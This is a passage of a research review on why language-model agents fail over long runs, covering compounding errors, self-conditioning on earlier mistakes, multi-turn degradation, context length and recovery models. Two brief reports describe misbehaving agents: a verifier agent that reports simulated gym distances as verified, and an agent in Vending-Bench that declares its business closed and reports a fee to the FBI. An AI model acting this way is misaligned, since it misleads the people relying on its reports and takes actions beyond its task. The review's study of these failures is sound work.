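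The gap remains when the worlds that no model passed are included, although the overall success rate on 20-subtask chains falls to 60.9%. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. At that rate it would complete 0.949^20, or 35%, of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7% across all eleven full-length worlds. The 90% confidence interval is wide because there are so few worlds, but even its lower end is above 35%, with a range of 45.5% to 90.9%.

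Results from other benchmarks are less consistent. As described earlier, *Beyond pass@1* found that Qwen3 30B did worse on long tasks than independent steps would predict. But across all ten models tested, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones. If steps were independent, the predicted success rate for a task four times as long would be the short-task average raised to the fourth power, or only 34%. Averaging separate predictions for each model would raise this figure somewhat, but the ten models together do not show the accelerating decline that *Beyond pass@1* reports for individual models.

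*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed as a law. In the alternative it describes, runs either go well or derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict. The API chains fit this description at the level of whole worlds. Such a split would also make the average hazard fall as derailed runs dropped out.

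### What happens from turn to turn

Studies that follow a conversation turn by turn can measure the hazard directly, which METR's tasks and the API chains don't allow. Li and colleagues did this over 36,951 turns, using 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. After a correct first answer, the user challenged the model up to eight times, for instance by asking "Are you sure?", claiming that most people disagreed or proposing a wrong answer.

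Li and colleagues studied which features of a conversation precede an inconsistent answer. They used software that turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the lists for consecutive user messages. They call this distance prompt-to-prompt drift. Cumulative drift is its running total since the start of the conversation.

To link these measures to failure they used a Cox model, the most common regression method in survival analysis:

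h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard at turn t that all conversations share, and each x is a measured feature, such as drift. Each feature's hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which the hazard changes when the feature increases by one unit. A ratio above 1 means more risk, and a ratio below 1 means less. Because the baseline can take any shape, hazard ratios show which conversations are riskier at a given turn, but not whether risk rises or falls from one turn to the next.

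Abrupt shifts were associated with much higher risk. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift was about 4.7. Cumulative drift had a ratio below 1, and Li and colleagues concluded that it protects a conversation, perhaps because language models adapt to a context that keeps changing. They repeated the analysis with a second type of statistical model, which predicts the time to failure instead of the hazard. In that analysis, high cumulative drift was associated with failure times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

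The protective effect of cumulative drift bears on whether survival makes a run safer, but there are reasons to doubt it. The second analysis uses summaries of drift over whole conversations. Because a running total can only grow, and longer conversations have more turns in which to accumulate drift, a high total may be a result of surviving rather than a cause. Li and colleagues also report that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 turns or more. If cumulative drift were protective, the high-drift conversations would be expected to last longer.

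Every follow-up came from a set of eight templates and concerned the same question, so a large shift meant that the user had switched from one kind of challenge to another, not that the topic had changed. A move from a mild query to a confident wrong answer may raise the hazard because the new message is more persuasive, regardless of how far it is from the previous one.

The hazard ratio of 4.7 is also an average over turns. The basic Cox model assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn (proportional hazards). Li and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it failed for prompt-to-prompt drift, so the effect of an abrupt shift depends on when it happens. They describe the overall risk in these conversations as accelerating, which fits poorly with the idea that models become less likely to fail after surviving a few challenges.

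Features of a conversation can still help to predict failure, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues turned their time-to-failure model into a monitor and tested it on 140 held-out conversations. It gave a warning before the first inconsistent answer in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of the failures and raised false alarms in 32% of the other conversations. These results are evidence against a single hazard common to all conversations, but they do not show that the hazard depends on history, because the monitor also used the subject, the difficulty of the question and which AI model was answering.

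### Early spikes and late peaks

The pooled result of Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow experiment looks like the clearest case of falling risk. The average hazard spiked at the first step and then stayed low, and only 17.6% of runs had ended by the last step. A reader who saw only this average might conclude that an agent that resists at first becomes much more reliable.

The early spike depended heavily on the agent's assigned persona. Like the child persona, instructions to play a senior or to crave marshmallows raised the hazard. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the spike shrank, the hazard became flatter, and almost every run lasted to the end. Much of the early risk therefore came from instructions given before the first step, and the average hazard fell as runs with those instructions dropped out.

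The hazard shapes of individual models are less clear-cut than their labels. GPT-4o-mini is labeled near-flat, but it claimed the small reward only about 15 times in roughly 10,000 runs. Its hazard was close to zero throughout, and 15 events over 20 steps are too few to show much of a pattern. The boundaries between the groups are also loose, since Bogdanov and colleagues list Qwen3-235B as near-flat in one place and early-spike in another.

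Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small are exceptions to any general rule that risk falls as a run survives. Their hazards peaked twice, with the second rise between steps 14 and 19. A Weibull curve cannot have two peaks, so fitting one to these runs would hide the later rise in risk.

The reasons agents gave for claiming the reward also changed over time. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the agents' last written thoughts into seven categories. Across all models, impulse or craving fell from 42.6% of early failures to 16.0% of late ones, while references to fatigue rose to 19.7% of late failures. Language models do not tire as people do, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the agents may be reproducing how people write about waiting. The prompt told the agent how many minutes had passed, so an agent could write about a long wait and act on it even if its own earlier replies had not made it less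 reliable.

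## How earlier mistakes raise the chance of later ones

Mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs, but this does not show that one mistake causes the next, because a hard task can produce mistakes from start to finish. Researchers can test for a causal effect with injected history, which means keeping the task fixed and changing only the errors in the model's earlier replies. Sinha and colleagues did this in 2025, and their experiment is the strongest evidence that failure is path-dependent.

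### The running-total experiment

The task is repeated addition. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The model does not need outside knowledge or a plan, so any mistake is a failure to carry out instructions it already has.

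Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on the task, with 100 runs each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would also leave fewer than half of the runs free of mistakes after 15 turns, so this result is still compatible with memoryless failure.

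Turn accuracy is more informative. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake does not count again at every later turn. (This measure would score the later steps in Serval's ledger experiment as correct, because the model kept counting correctly from a wrong number.) Turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on. Models made errors when they had to look up numbers, add them and keep track of a total. They stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, so the arithmetic itself was not the difficulty.

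The context gets longer during such a run, and the number of errors in it grows. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, so a longer context does some damage by itself. It was lower still when the history contained errors, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. The histories had the same format and number of turns, so the additional loss must come from the errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

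Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but all three got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Wrong totals in the history also act as examples, and a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue the pattern. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, so there is little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

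The experiment varied the share of errors across a whole history, so it shows that many mistakes do harm, but not how much a single mistake raises the hazard at the next turn.

Removing all but the most recent turns from the context helped Gemma 3 12B keep going for longer. This works because the next total depends only on the last total and the new number, whereas most conversations also depend on older turns. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context window sooner. Qwen3 models often made new arithmetic errors while checking.

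### Whether reasoning before answering removes the effect

Those results came from models that replied immediately. Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same regardless of the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not have this effect.

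Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deleted the models' earlier reasoning from the context, so they started their reasoning over at each turn. If the deletion is what protects the Qwen3 models, recent Claude models would lack that protection, because they keep their earlier reasoning by default.

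The models' reasoning did not mention their earlier answers, which suggests that they avoided the errors by ignoring their own replies rather than by finding and correcting mistakes in them. This was possible because the dictionary and the user's messages contained everything needed to work out the total again. But an agent editing a program it wrote 50 steps ago has to build on its earlier work.

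Reasoning does not fully protect a model from earlier mistakes on the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and told them to check each attempt before writing their own solution. The failed attempts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task. Accuracy was usually 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models saw no earlier attempts. The table shows results for six of the models on 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem.

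| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The strongest models' performance dropped little. GPT-5 did slightly better on another set of competition problems when shown one wrong attempt, and its losses elsewhere could partly be noise because there were so few problems. But the effect on the other models was large, and it remained when the prompt stated that the earlier attempt was wrong.

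Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to study what the models took from the failed attempts. In this game, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different the two solutions are. After seeing a wrong attempt, models wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch. They reused parts of its structure even while trying to produce something new.

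Other models made most of these mistakes, but one test used a model's own mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, and its accuracy fell with each revision. When the same model instead solved each problem several times independently and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary situation, in which the assistant has already given a wrong answer and the user asks again without pointing out the mistake. The researchers wrote the wrong answer into the conversation themselves. With it there, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on spatial reasoning problems and 40% worse on programming problems. In tests on smaller open-weight models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once reduced performance by at least another 14%.

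Nam and colleagues also found that models were less likely to try a different approach when the history contained a correct solution. So models tend to stay close to whatever the context contains, which can cause failures when it contains a mistake. Training can weaken this tendency. Models that Nam and colleagues trained on conversations with planted errors did 43% to 60% better in faulty contexts than models given the same kind of training without the errors.

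### Instructions that arrive over several turns

In these experiments the researchers supplied the mistakes, but Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, created conditions in which models tend to make their own. They took 600 instructions that a model could normally handle in one message and split each into several pieces. One problem asks how long a boy called Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and some melt. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for his snowball fight, then supplies one fact per turn.

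Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, with another language model playing the user. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given all the pieces in a single message still reached 95% of their performance on the original instruction.

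Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and divided the loss into aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, which shows how well a model does when things go well. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, and the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged 50 points out of 100. Laban and colleagues concluded that models mostly keep their ability but become much less consistent, because they do not recover once they take a wrong turn.

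Some of that contrast comes from how these measures work. Four of the six tasks are scored 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, and in six of ten when the instruction arrives in pieces. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A model with a 60% chance of success in each run, and no wrong turns to recover from, could produce the same numbers.

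The transcripts are more direct evidence of wrong turns. Models often proposed a complete answer before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept those assumptions when the user supplied the facts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

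A further test comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. The user repeated all the facts in one final message, so the model had everything it would have had in a single-message version of the task, plus the record of its own earlier attempts. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same facts with no conversation before them and 59.1 when the user never repeated them. Repeating the facts recovered a little over half of the loss, and the rest presumably came from the earlier conversation.

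When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two pieces, and the loss did not grow steadily with the number of turns. This looks more like a one-off effect of answering too early than a risk that accumulates from turn to turn.

### What a model's own replies contribute

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of earlier replies by removing them. They ran the split instructions on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replayed the same user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

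Among tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another occasion. The 51% therefore overstates how many failures the earlier replies had caused, and the net gain is a more reliable measure of their effect.

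Removing the model's replies raised the average score across all tasks by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This closed roughly a seventh of the average gap between full and split instructions, which was about 0.19. The gain did not come from the shorter context. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version.

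Without the model's earlier replies, scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that involve calling software tools but fell by 0.13 on programming, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall. Those replies contain useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting them all shows only the net effect. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* therefore also replaced one reply at a time, in 237 conversations where the model had done worse with split instructions. In 48% of the conversations whose tasks had right and wrong answers, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success. However, each conversation had about six replies to replace, so the outcome had about six chances to change by luck.

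Newer models still lose accuracy when instructions arrive in pieces, though somewhat less. When Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33% instead of 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss in question answering too, with and without a document search tool. With the tool, the loss was partly because a question spread over several messages brought up different documents than the same question asked in one message.

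Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to wait until they had enough information, then answer as they would have if given everything at once. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. If a small model can learn this, the tendency to answer too early and get stuck comes from training and is not a fixed property of language models.

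### Mistakes in agent runs

Evidence from agents doing realistic work is mostly correlational, but the association is very strong. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These figures do not show how much a mistake raises the chance of the next one, because wrong steps would cluster in difficult tasks even if no step affected another. The labels also add to the clustering. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong if the evidence available to the agent was against it and it leads away from any solution, so an agent that follows a hopeless plan for five steps is counted as making five mistakes. Turn accuracy in the running-total experiment avoids this repeated counting.

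Streaks of wrong steps are usually short. If the chance of a wrong step depended only on the previous step, a streak would last on average 1.7 steps in software engineering (1/(1 − 0.404)) and 2.4 steps in computer use. But an agent can return to sensible actions without repairing the damage. In 84% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step was correct when judged by itself.

Recovery depended on the feedback the agent received. Software engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks after a mistake. Without an error message, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

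Mistakes later in a run were more often consequences of earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues had a language model classify each mistake as new or inherited, and the share classified as new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Some decline is unavoidable, because the first mistake in a run cannot be inherited.

Wang and colleagues traced mistakes through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They used a language model to identify the earliest mistake in each run whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two data sets, that mistake occurred a median of 18% of the way through.

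First mistakes would tend to come somewhat early even if the chance of making one were constant. In a 100-step run with a 3% chance at every step, half of the runs that go wrong do so within the first 21 steps. But most of the runs in this study were much shorter than that, and in short runs a constant chance would put the typical first mistake closer to the middle. The gap between the mistake and the failure is more informative, because it shows that the agents were working from something false for most of the run.

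The agents often had the information to correct the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs the system did respond, usually by trying again or changing its plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

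Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures cannot show how often agents make the same mistakes and still succeed. Sinha and colleagues' search for self-conditioning in realistic tasks has the same limitation. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning.

### Correcting the record when the mistake remains

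If mistakes in the context cause further mistakes, one remedy to try is editing them out. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with agents whose mistakes also had effects outside the context. The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had just entered a wrong value, saved the state of each run, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there with different versions of the history.

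Pakhomov and colleagues measured the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that the agent got right, including the one with the wrong value if it was among them. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The share fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history.

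Both edits showed the model the correct value, so seeing it was not enough. This may be because the model uses its history as a list of what remains to be done. The wrong square was among the scored ones in 272 of the 319 cases, and a model that treats a square as finished is unlikely to go back to it.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents that had just changed a database, then varied both the message reporting the result and whether the change was actually in the database. When the change was missing, agents completed 45% of tasks after a message reporting failure and 28% after one reporting success. When the change was present, they completed 38% after a failure message and 49% after a success message.

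These experiments establish cause and effect, because the starting state was identical and only the history or the database differed. They also limit what the running-total results imply for agents. Deleting old turns worked on the running-total task because the mistakes existed only in the text. On the grid task, mismatches between the agent's record and the actual grid are not rare. In 393 of the 1,074 runs in which an agent declared itself finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered.

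### How much recovery is worth

A simple model shows why the ability to recover matters so much. In it, a run is clean, contaminated by a mistake, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q and otherwise stays clean. A contaminated run fails with probability b, becomes clean again with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. Once a run has failed, it stays failed.

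Let C_t be the share of runs that are clean after t steps and K_t the share that are contaminated. Then

C_(t+1) = (1 − q) × C_t + r × K_t

K_(t+1) = q × C_t + (1 − b − r) × K_t

and survival is S_t = C_t + K_t. Take q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and start with every run clean. After one step, 97% are clean and 3% are contaminated. If no run ever recovers (r = 0), 94.09% are clean after two steps, 5.76% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. Continuing in this way gives

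S_N = 2.5 × 0.97^N − 1.5 × 0.95^N

which is 0.11 at step 100. If contaminated runs recover with probability 0.25 at each step, survival at step 100 is 0.64.

A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability b/(b + r), so a run is contaminated (b + r)/b times on average before it fails. Each contamination takes an average of 1/q steps to arrive and lasts an average of 1/(b + r) steps, so the average time to failure is (b + r)/(q × b) + 1/b steps.

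| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Contaminations that end in failure | Average steps to failure | Survival at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 53 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 87 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 120 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 220 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 387 | 77% |

Matching this by preventing mistakes alone would require a large reduction in q. Halving q to 0.015 without recovery raises survival at 100 steps from 11% to 31%, the same increase that a 5% chance of recovery per step gives. To reach 64% without recovery, q would have to fall below 0.006, less than a fifth of its original value.

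Recovery also changes the observed hazard. The hazard at each step is b multiplied by the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. Without recovery, that share keeps growing. By step 100 it is 57%, and the hazard has risen from zero to 2.8% per step. With r = 0.25, the share levels off at about 9% within about ten steps, and the hazard then stays near 0.46%. The average hazard is again flat even though failure is path-dependent.

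The values of b and r are illustrative, and no study described above measures them directly. Using a single r for every mistake is also too simple. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents recovered far more often where tests exposed the mistake. In the runs Wang and colleagues studied, a new plan often left the original mistake in place. An agent might therefore recover quickly from a mistyped command and almost never from a false belief about what the user wants.

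## Whether length itself or the content of the context does the damage

An agent's context gets longer as it works, and it also fills with old results, abandoned plans and mistakes. If length causes the failures, the hazard depends only on the number of tokens in the context, so it rises over time regardless of the path taken. Any two runs with 30,000 tokens of context are then equally at risk, and a tester can measure that risk by padding a short task with filler. If content causes the failures, two runs of equal length can have very different hazards, and filler will not reproduce the failures of a real run.

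### Padding a short problem

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case that length itself does the damage, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took problems that models could usually solve and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they checked that the model could still find the facts by asking it to recite the problem. With 30,000 tokens added, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, word for word, but its accuracy on them still fell by 24.2%.

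Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces to remove the distraction. Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task. Finally, they masked the filler, so the models could not read it but the question kept its distant position. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points at 30,000 tokens, and Llama's score on programming problems dropped from 57% to 7%.

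Commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding up variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Claude's MMLU score, however, fell from 82% to 15%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers and not just reasoning badly.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave the decline its popular name. Chroma, a company that sells search tools for AI applications, tested 18 models on simple tasks, and every model got worse as the input grew. In one test, models answered questions about a chat history, given either all of it (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300). All did better with the short version, although much of the gap for Claude models came from their declining to answer.

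Some of Chroma's other comparisons held length fixed, and content still affected accuracy. Adding one sentence that resembled the answer lowered accuracy. Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text raised accuracy across the 18 models, though nobody has explained why.

Chroma also asked models to copy strings of repeated words, and scores fell as the strings got longer. A constant hazard could produce a decline like this. If a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of going off track at each word and never recovers, it will copy on average 91% of a 1,000-word string correctly but only 43% of a 10,000-word one.

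### Neutral text and competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, replied directly to Du and colleagues. Liu hid one sentence in a long context, giving a four-digit code for a noun such as "river", and asked the model for the code. The rest of the context was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of similar sentences giving codes for randomly chosen nouns, sometimes including the noun Liu asked about.

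With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. With competing sentences, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a rival code for the noun in question. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, one rival code typically cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter of its value in a short context, and six or more cut it to about 3%.

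The explanation Liu tests is that the rivals draw away attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The weights add up to one, so the share left for the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the score of the evidence and each s_j is the score of another token. Suppose the evidence scores 8 and neutral tokens score 0. A thousand neutral tokens leave the evidence with 75% of the attention, but three rivals that also score 8 leave it with 25%. The formula does not rule out an effect of length, since 32,000 neutral tokens would leave only 9%. Whether length matters depends on how low neutral text scores in practice.

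Across 126,473 trials on five models, measured attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. These results are correlational because Liu did not alter the attention directly.

Liu also repeated the masking test. At 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. Masking creates a long gap in the position numbers, which does not occur in training, so Du and colleagues' masked result may be due to the gap instead of the length. Blank spaces are also unusual text. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no padding. With 4,096 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% when the padding was neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was spaces.

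These results weaken the case that length alone does the damage, but only for finding facts in small models. The largest model in Liu's retrieval tests has 3 billion parameters. Length could still harm reasoning, because Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

Competition may also explain part of an earlier result. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct. By turn 100, the history was longer and also contained 99 old totals in the same format as the new one, which may have competed with it.

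### Results on 2026 models

Newer models still do worse with long inputs. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models olympiad mathematics problems along with long irrelevant text, and scores fell by 9% for Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems. A model can therefore do worse even when it finds every fact it needs, because it stops reasoning sooner.

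The decline also depends on the type of task. In *LEAPS* (2026), which compares inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, performance fell much more on tracking a changing state and learning patterns than on recalling facts. Agents do a lot of state tracking, so fact-recall tests probably understate their decline.

Two studies compared agent runs of similar length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave nine models software repairs that depended on one another. Beyond a depth of four dependent repairs, success kept falling even though contexts hardly grew. Success also fell with depth among runs whose contexts were about equally long, so length alone cannot explain the decline.

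Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found signs that both the length and the content of the context do damage. They studied four large open-weight models answering hard questions by searching the web or a document collection. As runs grew longer, but long before the context window was full, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that they said they could not confirm. This happened even on questions that the same model usually answered correctly.

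Xia and colleagues had another model label each step in GLM-4.7's runs as a struggle if the agent kept failing or made no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps were more likely to end in these failures, and so were longer runs when the share of struggling steps was similar. Harder questions could cause both the struggling and the length, so these comparisons do not establish what caused the failures. Telling the agent to keep searching only reduced the share of runs ending in these failures from 58.2% to 57.8% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions.

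### The 400-step ledger

Serval's ledger experiment separates length from content more cleanly, because it tracks several skills through the same run. At each of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to keep the counter and also repeat the code in capitals and add the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval scored the counter, duplicate detection and processing of the current record separately.

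The counter never failed in the undisturbed runs, while the recognition hazard rose about sixfold after step 200. The hazard of a processing error stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Length therefore did not harm every skill equally, although the data do not rule out a doubling of processing errors.

The rise in recognition errors is not clear evidence of a decline with length either, because the hardest repeats could only come late. Repeats of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier occurred throughout, and the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. Most of the late misses were repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier. The growing number of false alarms could come from competition among the codes already in the context. Earlier mistakes do not seem to be necessary for the hazard to rise, since it also rose when Serval counted only steps with no previous error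 of any kind, but that check rests on only five late errors on each of the two computers used.

The counter failed in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 on the second computer, when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. The block appeared only in the current message, not in the history, so the context at step 100 was about 6,700 tokens long instead of 5,900. Half of the disturbed runs had made their first counter error by about step 114. Undisturbed runs reached step 400 without a counter error, even though their contexts were by then several times as long, so the number of tokens cannot account for the difference.

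The meaning of the added text did not seem to matter much. A shorter block listing the codes already seen, which should have been useful, broke the counter sooner, at a median of step 18. A block of made-up codes in the same layout broke it at about step 16. Serval suspects the layout is the cause but could not confirm it.

Once the counter was wrong, it tended to stay wrong, because the model took the count from its own previous line. This is why the planted error described earlier persisted until reminders corrected it. Serval then tested whether reminders also work while the irrelevant text continues, using 20 runs of 200 steps per condition.

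| Text added to the messages | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| None (from the earlier runs) | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and one reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant block and a reminder before every message after the first | 0 of 20 | 0% |

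The repeated reminder made the context slightly longer and removed every error. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed a reminder, five never returned to the right count, four returned to it and stayed there, and four returned to it but later lost it again. The other two relapsed almost at once or ended too soon to tell.

These results come from one small model, which worked in French and did not reason before answering. Larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates far more reliably, with hazards about 8 times lower at 14 billion parameters and 28 times lower at 32 billion. The reminders came from software that had the true count, and a real agent may have no such source.

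### Agents that run a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) looked for the effect of length in a more realistic task, *Vending-Bench*. Agents ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. They had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices, for up to 2,000 messages. A run used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 at any time and could save notes elsewhere. Every model could read at least 100,000 tokens, so no context came close to the model's limit.

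Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Derailments usually began with a small false belief. An agent would read an expected delivery date, assume the goods had already arrived, and get an error when it tried to stock the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude instead declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

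Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the 30,000-token window filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, o3-mini 34 days after, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 24 days before. Across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing length could not be the whole explanation.

The late failures are weaker evidence against length as the cause than they seem, because if a full window raised the hazard to a new constant level, runs would keep failing long after it filled. The transcripts are more persuasive, because they show derailments starting from a particular misunderstanding rather than a gradual loss of ability.

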